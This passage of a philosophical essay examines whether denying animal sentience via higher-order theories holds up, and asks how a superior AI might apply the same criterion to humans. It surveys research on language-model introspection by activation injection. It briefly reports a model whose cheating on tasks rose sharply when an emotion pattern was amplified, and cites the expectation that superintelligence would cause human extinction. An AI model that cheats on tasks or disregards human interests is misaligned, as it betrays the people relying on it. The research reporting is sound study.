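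Yudkowsky can again reply that these are memories. The commenter's brain may have stored a record of his thoughts that he experienced only when he looked back. Tomasik adds that people can seem to remember being conscious during events that never happened. A commenter on Rival Voices's post applied the same idea to dreams, suggesting that people may not be conscious while they dream and may only experience the memory after waking.

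This reply is hard to refute, since even asking people about their experience in the middle of a task makes them reflect on it. But it is a strange account of pain. Remembering last year's toothache is at most mildly unpleasant. If all experience came from memory, hours of unreflective agony would amount to a little unpleasantness afterward, or to nothing if the person forgot. Memory can't account for newborns' experience either, because almost nobody remembers being a newborn.

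Tomasik mentions another possibility, that people's brains always notice, in some basic, implicit way, that they are conscious. Then absorbed adults would be conscious, and so would dreamers if the process continues during sleep. But such a basic process might also occur in pigs.

A better defense requires only that a person have a self-model, not that she be using it. Carruthers's 2000 theory similarly required only that an experience be available to higher-order thought. The worker still has a self-model when she concentrates on a repair, so her burn can hurt, while pigs and newborns remain excluded. This is probably the most defensible version of the view, but its defender can no longer use the comparison with a refrigerator light. If the worker's burn can hurt while she isn't using her self-model, the defender has to explain what the unused self-model contributes to the pain, and why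 a pig's burn can't hurt without one.

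## Whether suffering without consciousness could still matter morally

Even if most animals lack phenomenal consciousness, concluding that they have no moral claim of their own requires the moral premise that only phenomenally conscious beings have such claims. Peter Carruthers once accepted that premise, then rejected it while still holding a theory on which almost no animals are conscious.

Suppose a loop of wire has closed around a hen's foot. She pulls at it, pecks at it, and keeps pulling even when someone puts down food she would normally run to. She wants to get free and can tell that she isn't, but she feels nothing, neither pain nor fear nor frustration. Does it matter, for her sake, whether anyone cuts the wire?

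Many philosophers think of a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce behavior, so she might want something even if she feels nothing. People also have plenty of desires that they aren't experiencing at the moment. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, gives the example of his wish for a holiday in the Seychelles, which he still has when he isn't thinking about it.

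### How Carruthers changed his mind

In his 1992 book *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers tentatively concluded that sympathy for animals is misplaced. His example was Penelope, a woman who acts as if her legs hurt but feels nothing. He thought her pains deserved no sympathy and that animals' pains were like hers.

In *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), Carruthers decided that Penelope was the wrong example. She is a conscious person who identifies with her conscious desires, so an unconscious desire for her leg to stop hurting seems foreign to her. She knows about it only from watching her own behavior, so she is no better placed than an onlooker to say whether frustrating it harms her. The hen has no conscious desires, so it can't regard its wish to get free as foreign.

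His new argument asks what a sympathetic observer should see as bad for a creature:

1. A pain is bad for someone because they want it to stop.
2. So the most basic psychological harm is the frustration of a desire.
3. A frustrated desire harms someone only if the frustration registers with them.
4. It can register without being felt. It is enough that an active desire for something meets an active belief that it hasn't happened.
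5. Someone whose desires are frustrated in this way is harmed even if they have no feeling of frustration.
6. It makes no difference whether they know that they have the desire.
7. So an animal that feels nothing can still be harmed, and sympathy for it can be appropriate.

To support step 1, Carruthers returns to the morphine patients who still feel their pain but don't mind it, and imagines a pure masochist who in some settings welcomes painful sensations for their own sake. These cases suggest that a painful sensation isn't enough for harm, but not that harm can occur without any feeling. Perhaps a pain is bad only when someone both feels it and wants it to stop. Carruthers replies that frustrated desires can harm people even when those desires have nothing to do with sensations, so the simplest view is that frustration is the whole harm in pain too. But those other frustrations usually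 feel bad as well, so he needs step 5 to show that the feeling isn't what matters.

Step 3 rules out harms that the person never learns about. Suppose a woman pays for a statue of her late husband, then leaves Earth forever in a rocket with no radio, and lightning later destroys the statue. Carruthers thinks this does not harm her, since she will never know, and that rebuilding the statue would not be a kindness to her. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* applies a similar requirement to benefits, using Derek Parfit's example of someone who meets a sick stranger once and hopes he will recover. On this view, if the stranger recovers but the well-wisher never finds out, the well-wisher's life has not gone any better. The hen meets the awareness requirement because she can tell that her foot is still stuck.

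Carruthers defends step 4 by comparing frustration with surprise. To be surprised, a creature needs a belief and a perception that contradicts it, but doesn't have to think about the belief. Similarly, to be frustrated, the hen needs a desire to be free and a belief that she isn't.

For step 5, Carruthers introduces Phenumb, a man who pursues goals and thinks them worthwhile but feels no satisfaction or disappointment when he succeeds or fails. Suppose Phenumb has struggled with a project for years and begs for help. Carruthers thinks people should feel some impulse to help him, even though success will bring him no feeling of satisfaction.

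Phenumb also knows what he wants and has preferences about his own desires, while the hen presumably doesn't. Carruthers argues that this difference isn't what matters, using the example of a smoker trying to quit. She craves a cigarette but wishes not to give in to the craving. That wish is being fulfilled, so anyone who sympathizes with her must be sympathizing with her frustrated craving. Animals have simple desires of that kind too.

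On this argument, the wire harms the hen, because Carruthers measures the importance of a desire by what a creature would give up to satisfy it, and the hen is giving up food.

### Whether harm needs someone who is conscious

Phenumb and the smoker are both conscious people. Phenumb sees, hears and feels pain in the ordinary way, and lacks only the feelings that go with success and failure. So even if his frustrated goals harm him, the hen's might not harm her if she isn't conscious, because things may be good or bad only for conscious subjects.

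In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers proposes that things are meaningful, and therefore valuable, only to a conscious being. A conscious person can value knowledge or friendship as well as pleasant experiences, but without consciousness nothing would matter to them. This resembles Yudkowsky's claim that a pig has nobody inside to enjoy its food. On this view, if the hen is not conscious, her struggle matters no more to her than a jammed door matters to the motor pushing it.

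Chalmers can therefore accept what Carruthers says about Phenumb. Chalmers argues that it would be monstrous to kill a "philosophical Vulcan", a conscious being that has goals but never feels pleasure, pain or any emotion, just to save an hour's drive. He has no such intuition about a zombie with the same goals.

Chalmers leans toward the moral premise, but he is not confident that beings without consciousness count for nothing. To test his view, he imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, and he thinks one should save the human. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of humanlike zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. He also allows that intelligence or agency might give a being some moral status without consciousness.

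Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, notes that an anesthetized patient's brain may enter states much like pain during surgery, and that people worry little about this if the patient feels nothing. This is weaker evidence for the premise than it might seem, because the patient isn't trying to get off the table. Someone can think that unfelt signals don't matter in a patient who wants nothing at the time, and still think that the hen's frustrated desire matters.

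Mogensen discusses a closer comparison from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Scientists find robots on another planet and establish that the robots have no experiences. The robots make art, have friends and raise families. A scientist catches a small one to cut it open, and its mother runs up and begs for its life. Kagan thinks cutting it open would obviously be wrong. Mogensen shares the intuition but doesn't give it much weight, because it is hard to imagine the mother pleading without imagining that she feels something. Carruthers gives the same explanation for why people assume animals are conscious.

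None of these examples settles what to think about the hen. The clearest examples of harm involve conscious people, or creatures that readers can hardly help imagining as conscious. When unfelt states seem not to matter, the example involves either a patient who isn't trying to do anything or a person like Penelope, who has other desires that she regards as her own.

### A small difference in the design of a mind

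Carruthers approached the question from psychology in his 2005 paper on why animal consciousness might not matter very much. On his theory, the only relevant difference between human minds and those of many animals may be that humans have an extra faculty for thinking about their own experiences. The rest, including perception, belief, desire and planning, could work in much the same way.

Suppose a woman's foot is caught in the same kind of wire. She and the hen act for the same reasons, as do the shopper and the monkey who pick ripe fruit. On Carruthers's theory, she would keep pulling even if she lost the extra faculty and felt nothing. It would be surprising if her struggle mattered only because of a faculty that contributes so little to it.

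But Carruthers calls the difference small because it does little to explain behavior, and such a difference can still be morally important. If a surgeon could make the woman's foot like Penelope's leg, she would behave almost as before, but she would probably be very grateful. Someone who thinks pain is bad because of how it feels can accept everything Carruthers says about the design of minds and conclude that the most important thing about pain has very little effect on behavior.

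### Which desires could matter

If every frustrated desire is a harm, moral concern may extend too far. Many philosophers think that companies literally have goals, so a company that missed its sales target would be harmed for its own sake. Mogensen points out that nobody feels sympathy for Samsung in such a case.

He avoids this result by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A dinner guest who leaves the last slice of pizza because taking it would be rude does what he most wants to do in one sense, but in another sense he gives up something he wants. Mogensen argues that only desires of the second kind, which involve a positive emotion toward the thing desired, affect how well someone's life goes. Aversions similarly involve negative emotions. A company has goals but no emotions, so missing a target doesn't harm it.

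This restriction is a problem for Carruthers's argument. If Phenumb has no emotions about his goals, not even unconscious ones, then on Mogensen's account failure doesn't make his life go worse, though he may still deserve respect for other reasons. Carruthers himself now draws a similar distinction in *Pleasure and Desire*, between desires that involve pleasure or displeasure and mere goals, and says that many philosophers confuse the two.

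So the hen's case depends on whether a creature can have an emotion without feeling it. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces did not change the mood people reported, but they changed how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. Skeptics reply that the faces may have caused feelings too slight or brief to report.

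These participants were also conscious people. An interviewer from the careers organization 80,000 Hours asked Mogensen whether a being with no capacity for consciousness could have emotions too. He saw no clear reason why not, but thought the question was open.

Fruit flies may have something like fear, whether or not they feel it. Researchers repeatedly passed an object overhead to simulate an approaching predator, and the flies moved and hopped more with each pass. They calmed down gradually, over tens of seconds. In another study, flies became more willing to explore open spaces after researchers gave them diazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety in people.

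On Mogensen's account, being stuck is bad for the hen if a state like this drives her to struggle, but not if she pulls on the wire only in the way that a company pursues a target. A real hen in her position probably has at least as much emotion as a fly. But Mogensen has only modest confidence that unfelt emotions are enough for moral status. He also finds it intuitive that the interests of a being without consciousness would count for little against those of a conscious one.

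Mogensen also doubts that consciousness is enough by itself for moral status. He describes a creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint impression of brightness. It has no thoughts, emotions or desires, so it is hard to say what anyone could owe it. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to give such a creature partial moral status, but he is less sure of this than he is about Vulcans. If Mogensen is right, a creature's moral importance depends on what it wants or cares about, and experience can't fully explain that importance even in conscious animals.

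### What materialism implies

In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) proposes that if a being consciously experiences what happens to its interests, those interests deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. On this principle, rescuers who could free only one of two hens should choose one that suffers over one that feels nothing. The principle leaves open whether the unfeeling hen has a weaker claim or none.

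Birch then argues that this principle causes problems for materialists, who think consciousness is a physical property of the brain. People learn what "conscious" means from their own experiences. In humans, those experiences always involve both a function, such as broadcasting information across the brain, and the particular arrangement of neurons that performs it, so the way people use the word doesn't determine which of the two it refers to. Birds may perform the same function with a different arrangement of neurons. If so, Birch thinks there may be no fact about whether a real hen is conscious, and therefore no fact about whether her interests deserve the higher priority. The problem would also affect fish and octopuses, and perhaps most animals other than mammals.

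He considers three ways to act in such cases. People could treat the hen as conscious or not, as long as they are consistent, but then an arbitrary choice would determine how they treat a vast number of animals. They could treat her exactly like an animal that is definitely conscious, but that seems wrong when they can save only one of the two from torture. Or they could protect her but give more weight to animals that are definitely conscious.

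Birch's objection to the last option is a kind of reciprocity argument. If some birds evolved human-level intelligence and developed a concept of consciousness from their own experiences, they could follow the same policy and discount the interests of humans, whose brains perform the function with different neurons. Even if people accepted the policy, it would not support denying animal sentience, which requires that hens definitely feel nothing.

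Kammerer thinks materialists should stop basing ethics on consciousness. People are sure that pain is bad because it seems obviously bad when they attend to it. He argues that if materialism is true, pain is not what it seems to be when people attend to it, so they should be less sure of what it seems to reveal about value. He would instead give a central role to desires, which he would define by what they do. Desires can be very simple or as complicated as a human's care for a friend, and he thinks the more sophisticated ones matter more. On this approach, the hen's desire to get free matters morally whether or not she feels anything.

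However, people can be wrong about what something is and still be right that it is bad. People who blamed the plague on foul air, for example, were right to fear the disease. Kammerer can answer that they had other evidence of its harm, whereas our only evidence that felt pain is especially bad seems to come from introspection. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, defends the moral importance of consciousness against Kammerer, and Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, replies that the problem remains. In any case, Kammerer's argument doesn't help people who claim that animals don't matter because they feel nothing, since it weakens their reason for thinking that feeling is what makes humans matter.

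### Which versions of the denial survive

In 1992, Carruthers thought sympathy for unfelt pain was out of place because nobody can imagine such pain from the inside. But people can sympathize with someone by understanding their situation, even if they can't imagine what it is like. Most people could want to help Phenumb, who feels nothing when succeeding, without knowing what that is like.

A person can still consistently hold that a being without experience has no moral claim at all, and Chalmers's suggestion that things matter only to conscious beings gives this view some support. But anyone who holds it must give the hen's frustrated desire a weight of exactly zero, and the thought experiments give little reason to be sure that this is right.

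The view that unfelt frustration matters much less than felt suffering is easier to defend. But on that view, the reciprocity argument does not need the claim that burning an animal hurts it. If the burn frustrates the animal's desires and this harms it even slightly, humans ought to take that harm into account.

### The contractualist reply

Carruthers's 1999 argument shows at most that sympathy for the hen would be appropriate, not that anyone owes it to her. He has consistently denied that anyone does, and he no longer bases this denial on what animals feel. In *The Animals Issue*, a later essay with the same title as his book, he assumes for the sake of argument that most animals consciously suffer, and says that nothing important depends on whether they do.

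He relies instead on contractualism, the view that moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree to. Rational agents, in his sense, are beings who can follow general rules and think about what would happen if everyone adopted them. In one version, they choose the rules without knowing their own place in society, and in another, each can veto any rule they could reasonably reject. Animals can't take part, and the participants can't begin by assuming that animals deserve protection, since the agreement is supposed to determine who does. So even if the hen were in agony, she would have no claim of her own to be freed.

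Babies and people with severe dementia can't take part either. But Carruthers argues that people are so attached to their children and elderly relatives that a society which left them unprotected would be unstable. Rational agents would therefore give moral standing to every human. This argument covers the dying newborn and the man who has lost his self-model, and it doesn't depend on either feeling anything. Carruthers doesn't think it covers pets, because attachment to them is usually weaker and may not be part of human nature. But the argument makes a baby's moral standing depend on how other people feel. If humans everywhere loved hens as much as their own children, hens would seem to have moral standing too, even though the hens themselves hadn't changed.

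Carruthers still thinks it can be wrong to hurt an animal. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth for good and uses her cat as a dartboard because she is bored. Nobody will ever find out, but he says this is wrong because it shows she is cruel, and cruelty is a vice because cruel people are likely to hurt other people. He accepts that this depends on culture. Where people don't connect their treatment of animals with their treatment of humans, someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the taste of its meat might not be showing cruelty. Many people will think the dog's suffering is a reason not to strangle it, whatever the culture.

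A contractualist can therefore reject the reciprocity argument without taking a position on whether animals feel pain. The contractualist disagrees with step 2, which says that the worker's burned hand counts because the burn hurts someone. Carruthers holds that it counts because the worker is a rational agent who could reasonably reject rules that ignored it.

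## What happens when an AI applies the same criterion to humans

A contractualist would tell the factory AI to spare the worker because she is a rational agent. Someone who denies animal sentience would tell it to spare her because the burn hurts her, and would add that a burn doesn't hurt a pig. The second reason works only if humans really are sentient, so that she would still meet the criterion if a far more capable mind applied it.

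Suppose the AI accepts the rest of the denial and agrees that a burn matters only if it hurts someone, and that nothing hurts a being that can't reflect on its own mental states. But the AI can follow its own reasoning in far more detail than the worker can follow hers, and her ability to reflect looks about as limited to the AI as a pig's looks to her. Does her burned hand still matter under the criterion they both accept?

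### A threshold or a scale

The criterion could work as a threshold. Any being that represents its own mental states in the right way could then have experiences, and reflecting better would make no difference. The worker would pass however capable the machines around her become.

The criterion could also work as a scale, with a being's experiences counting for more the better it can self-reflect. The worker's burn would then matter more than a pig's but much less than an injury to the AI. If the AI also treated small amounts of self-reflection as none, as people might do with pigs, her burn would count for nothing.

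In 2009 the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that enhanced humans were unlikely to have a higher moral status than ordinary people, because he saw personhood as a threshold. In his view, persons are beings capable of practical reasoning, or of holding one another accountable. Improving a creature's reasoning can raise its status by making it a person, but further improvements don't raise it again. This is plausible because others have to reason with a being that can respond to reasons instead of just manipulating it, and it is hard to see what comparable new duty they would have toward a being that responds to reasons even better.

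One objection is that if extra mental abilities can turn an animal into a person, even more of them might turn a person into a being with higher status. Buchanan's defenders can answer that nobody has described an ability that would do this. But humans may be no better able to describe one than pigs are to describe accountability. People also have a selfish reason to hope that no higher status exists, and their hope is not evidence that it doesn't.

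Buchanan's threshold concerns rational agency, so we can't simply apply it to experience, but a threshold may suit experience even better. If Carruthers is right that there either is something it is like to be in a state or there isn't, then the worker either feels pain or doesn't, even if better minds exist elsewhere.

Even if passing a threshold gave the worker equal status, the AI might have more or stronger interests that could outweigh hers. But her burn would still have some weight, which is all the reciprocity argument requires.

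### Whether anyone chose where the line falls

People invite suspicion when they rank beings by an ability and put the cutoff just below themselves. The AI could do the same, for instance by requiring that a mind be able to trace each step of its own reasoning, and it might justify this much as people justify their own cutoff.

The best reply is that nobody chooses the threshold for felt pain. If the theory premise is true, pain becomes felt once a mind represents its own states in a certain way, and a more intelligent judge would locate that threshold more accurately without moving it. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but people still have to know where the threshold is. The worker knows that she is above it because her hand hurts, but she can't know in the same way that pigs are below it. Nor can the AI know in that way that she is above it. It hears her say "that hurts" after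 an injury, much as she hears a pig scream.

Yudkowsky has an answer on the worker's behalf. If consciousness is whatever process leads people to say, correctly, that they have experiences, humans could hardly fail the test, and the AI could look for that process in the worker's brain. It could also consider where the idea of experience came from. A child can learn the words from adults, but humanity had no other species to copy them from, so something in human minds must have led people to talk about experience. A pig's scream provides no comparable evidence.

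This is a good argument for the human premise. But the AI could still ask whether human talk of experience comes from real reflection, and psychologists have given some reasons to doubt that it does.

### What people get wrong about their own minds

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's review of psychological experiments, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. Sometimes people don't notice something that influenced them, and sometimes they notice it but don't realize it had any effect.

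*What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes one of these experiments. Researchers in a shopping mall asked passersby to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, but when the researchers asked them why, nobody mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in such situations rely on general ideas about why people choose things, rather than observing the causes of their own choices.

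The problem goes beyond shopping. In *Self-Knowledge*, a later review, Wilson and Dunn conclude that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness, including many processes involved in perception, personality and attitudes.

In a 2011 book, Carruthers argued that people learn what they think largely by interpreting themselves, using the same kind of inference they use to work out what others think. If he is right, much of what people call looking inward is closer to guessing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) contrasts his view with the inner-sense and higher-order thought views.

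The AI could use this evidence to turn the denial against humans:

1. A being feels pain only if it reflects on its own mental states.
2. Humans mostly guess about their mental states, and they often guess wrong.
3. A being that only guesses about its mental states doesn't really reflect on them.
4. So humans don't feel pain, and the worker's burn doesn't hurt anyone.

### An inaccurate self-model may be enough

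There are two good replies, one of which concerns step 2. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who take the stocking experiment to show that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. The shoppers were wrong about what caused their preference, but they may well have been right that they had one. Similarly, the worker may not know why she touched the pipe, but that doesn't show she is wrong about being in pain. Carruthers's claim about self-interpretation is also mainly about thoughts such as beliefs and decisions, and he allows that people know their sensations more directly.

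The other reply is that step 3 is false on most higher-order theories, because they require a mind to represent its own states but not to describe them accurately. Rosenthal thinks that dental patients who mistake fear and vibration for pain are in pain. Yudkowsky's approach also allows for error, since Soares expects people's concept of consciousness to change as they learn more. So even if the worker represents her own mind inaccurately, she still represents it.

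This protects the worker, but it also makes it harder to exclude the pig. If a crude and often mistaken self-model is enough for experience, people can't dismiss a pig's self-model just because it would be cruder than theirs. They have to claim that the pig has no self-model of the relevant kind. That could be true, since having an inaccurate concept of pain is different from having none, but researchers have barely tested pigs for such a self-model.

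### Looking for introspection in a language model

The same criterion applies to AI systems. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can describe their own thinking fluently, but this proves little because they learned from text by people who describe theirs. Researchers have therefore changed a model's internal processing and checked whether the model can detect the change.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, which the AI company Anthropic first published in 2025. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the numbers it computes in each layer are called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt asking about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern that roughly represented bread.

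Next, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he added the bread pattern to its activations while it answered. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before using the word, since otherwise it could have noticed the change by reading its own answer.

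With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials across 50 concepts. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it more likely to wrongly answer yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also injected the matching concept into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The shoppers similarly made up reasons for their choice of stockings.

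Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, only 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the injection. He also says he did not directly show that the model represents its own states as mental states, and he takes no position on whether it has experiences.

### Replications and a missing apple

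Lederman and Mahowald soon repeated the experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), testing 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither reported one in a few dozen trials without an injection.

But even at the best layers, the models correctly identified the concept the thought was about only 13% to 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and then make up the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of humans.

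At one of the settings where Qwen most often reported injected thoughts, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either claim, so a tendency to say yes may explain part of the result but doesn't explain all of it.

Training seems to affect what the models report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that a version of Google's Gemma 3 without the later stages of training reported detecting an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished model detected 11% of injections, with no false alarms. When the researchers removed the part of its activations that makes it refuse requests, it detected 64%, with 7% false alarms. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly reports that a model's internal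 probabilities can reflect an injection even when its answer denies there was one. A model's denial that it is aware of its own states is therefore weak evidence that it lacks such awareness.

### Noticing that something is odd

Singh and colleagues doubt that any of this is introspection in a strong sense. In Lindsey's experiment, something was odd only on the trials where someone had changed the model's activations, so a model could succeed by detecting oddness. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had distinguished injections from ordinary trials, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't tell prompt manipulation from injection.

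In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text, and the model had to say which place or answer "none". Three smaller models chose the right place on 44%, 54% and 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random patterns of the same size didn't produce this result, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance. But one model also reported a change on more than a third of the trials where nothing was injected. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting a change inside oneself counts as introspection if the report depends on the change in the right way.

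Models have done worse on other tests. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that none of eight models could tell a real intervention from a fake one, although a simple statistical method could do so from the same activations in two of them. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers changed words in 19 models' answers while the models were still writing them. The change had an internal effect in all 19, making the text after it less predictable to the model. But the models almost never reported tampering, and when they mentioned something odd, they attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) concludes from such studies that performance depends on the task and on how researchers intervene.

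Singh and colleagues point out that this dispute closely resembles the one about monkeys. Carruthers replied that Hampton's macaques may not have represented their own uncertainty, and anyone who accepts that reply should be equally cautious about a model that reports an injected thought. People who count the model's reports as reflection have little reason not to count the macaques' choices as well.

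There is almost no evidence of self-representation in pigs, so someone who ranked beings only by the existing evidence of it would have to put some language models above pigs.

### Whether a higher-order theory would count it

The ranking would be surprising, but it wouldn't mean that language models are conscious on every higher-order theory. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too high. The program could be very accurate without representing anything as a state of its own mind, and a language model that detects oddness might be doing something similar. An inner-sense theorist might accept a fairly simple monitor, but Rosenthal requires a thought that one is in a particular mental state.

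The dispute about higher-order states that have no target also matters here. On Gennaro's view, a model that represented itself as being in pain would feel pain only if it also had a pain to represent, whereas on Rosenthal's and Brown's views, it could suffer even if nothing else in it resembled pain. Language models also seem more likely than pigs to have the language-like thoughts that Rolls requires. Theories that refer to the prefrontal cortex exclude language models if the tissue itself matters, but may not if another system can perform the same function.

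In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) compare current language models with the requirements of several theories. They find that a model has a partial self-model within a conversation but none that persists between conversations. They regard the injection experiments as some of the best evidence that models have access to their own states, but think this evidence leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be a model.

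They also describe a possible first-order state. Researchers found patterns for 171 emotion concepts in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they strengthened the pattern for "desperate", the model's rate of cheating on tasks rose from about 5% to 70%. So the pattern affects what the model does, somewhat as an emotion would. The researchers took no position on whether the model feels anything.

Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that combines this kind of evidence with a person's confidence in different theories. Its estimates of the probability that current language models can be conscious range from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range only shows how much the assumptions matter.

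They also point out that an animal crying out in pain didn't learn to do so by imitating creatures in pain, whereas a language model learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats such talk as a learned pattern and not as evidence of experience. So a pig's behavior may be better evidence of pain than anything a chatbot says, even if the chatbot is better at reporting its own states. People who rank language models above pigs disregard that evidence because of the theory premise.

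### What Yudkowsky and Soares expect

Yudkowsky doesn't have to accept the ranking, because he claims only that a reflective self-model is necessary for experience, not that it is sufficient. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares say their best guess is that most AIs smarter than humans would not be conscious by default. They point out that robot arms work without the blood that human arms need. Similarly, an AI could reflect on its own thinking without the felt experience that humans may use to do so.

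The claim that an AI could reflect without experiencing anything is consistent with denying that pigs feel pain. The pig would lack reflection, and the AI would lack something else that experience requires. But the claim makes it harder for an outside observer to defend the premise that humans feel pain. If reflection can occur without experience, the AI can't infer that the worker feels pain just from seeing that she reflects. It would also have to know what else experience requires, which Yudkowsky has not said publicly, and find that in her brain.

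Yudkowsky and Soares think conscious AIs would deserve rights and good treatment, and that for now companies should make their systems as unlikely to be conscious as they can. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if such systems did merit moral consideration, even making them safe could wrong them.

They are much less optimistic about how an AI would treat humans. They expect a superintelligence built any time soon to cause human extinction, whether or not it is conscious, and note that being conscious is different from valuing consciousness. An AI could therefore agree that the worker's burn hurts her and still not care. The AI's indifference would not make the human premise false, because that premise is only about whether she has a claim.

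### Superintelligent judges and artificial persons

Van Belle considers a superintelligence that does care about morality. He assumes that it is sentient, has moral beliefs and acts on them. He lists eight principles it might hold, gives his tentative confidence in each, and says that no empirical evidence supports them.

Some of the principles would affect the worker differently. Van Belle is highly confident in the gradualist principle, which would give humans fewer privileges than more sentient beings. He is equally confident in a precautionary principle, under which it is better to protect a being that may not be sentient than to risk making it suffer. An AI that followed the precautionary principle would spare the worker even if it doubted that humans feel anything, but it would have the same reason to spare pigs. He has little confidence that more sentient beings would be more moral,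 or that an AI would favor humans because they created it.

His paper doesn't show that moral status comes in degrees. He assumes that beings can be more or less sentient than humans, and he proposes the gradualist principle for discussion without defending it against a threshold view like Buchanan's.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that people count as full and equal members of society if they have two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of what is good in life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI that felt nothing could be a person with the same moral status as a human.

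They argue for this conclusion from Rawls's conception of a person, so someone who rejects that conception need not accept the conclusion. They don't claim that artificial persons exist. They think that current systems lack the two powers and that future ones will not develop them by accident, though developers may soon be able to deliberately build them in.

On this view, an AI's greater intelligence would not give it higher status than the worker, since both would have the two powers. They could have equal status and still be treated differently, because humans and AIs would need different things. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark that nobody really disagrees that pigs are sentient, "but it doesn't do them much good". Yudkowsky does disagree. He couldn't use their threshold to protect humans without giving up the moral premise, because under it an artificial person would have moral claims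 without feeling anything.

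## Acting on the denial when it may be wrong

Someone can think the denial is probably true and still be wrong to act on it. A person who fires a gun into the air will probably hit nobody, but firing it for fun is still wrong because the bullet might come down on someone. Huemer uses this example in *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism* to argue that whether a risk is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how good the reason is for taking the risk. People drive to work even though they might kill a pedestrian, but they would not let a neighbor keep a nuclear bomb in his basement, even if it were less likely to go off than a driver is to kill someone.

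### How doubts about the premises combine

The denial excludes animals only if the theory, animal and moral premises are all true. (The human premise protects the factory worker but makes no difference to animals.) Someone who is 90% sure of each premise should be only about 73% sure of all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To be 90% sure of all three, they would need to be about 96.5% sure of each.

This multiplication is correct only if each probability takes the earlier premises for granted:

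P(denial) = P(theory) × P(animal, given theory) × P(moral, given theory and animal)

The middle term is the probability that most animals lack the required kind of reflection, if experience requires it. It depends heavily on which version of the theory is true. Suppose someone sympathetic to the denial gives a 60% chance to a demanding version like Rolls's and 20% to an undemanding one like Gennaro's. They think farmed animals have a 95% chance of failing the demanding requirement, but only a 25% chance of failing the undemanding one. The chance that the theory and animal premises are both true is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 62%. If they are also 85% sure of the moral premise, the probability of the denial is about 53%.

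The same person could easily get a higher number by mistake. They might be 80% sure that experience requires some higher-order state and 95% sure that pigs can't reflect on their own thoughts, then multiply those figures by 85% to get about 65%. That result is too high because the 80% includes the undemanding version of the theory, while the 95% applies only to the demanding one.

Confidence in the moral premise may also change once a person supposes that the other two are true, as it did for Carruthers.

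These figures are illustrative, and the probability that animals have no moral claims could be higher than 53%. Animals might lack feelings for a reason unrelated to reflection, or contractualists might be right that animals have no claims even if they suffer. Someone who believes either can raise the figure, but needs a separate argument to do so.

### Probabilities that people have given

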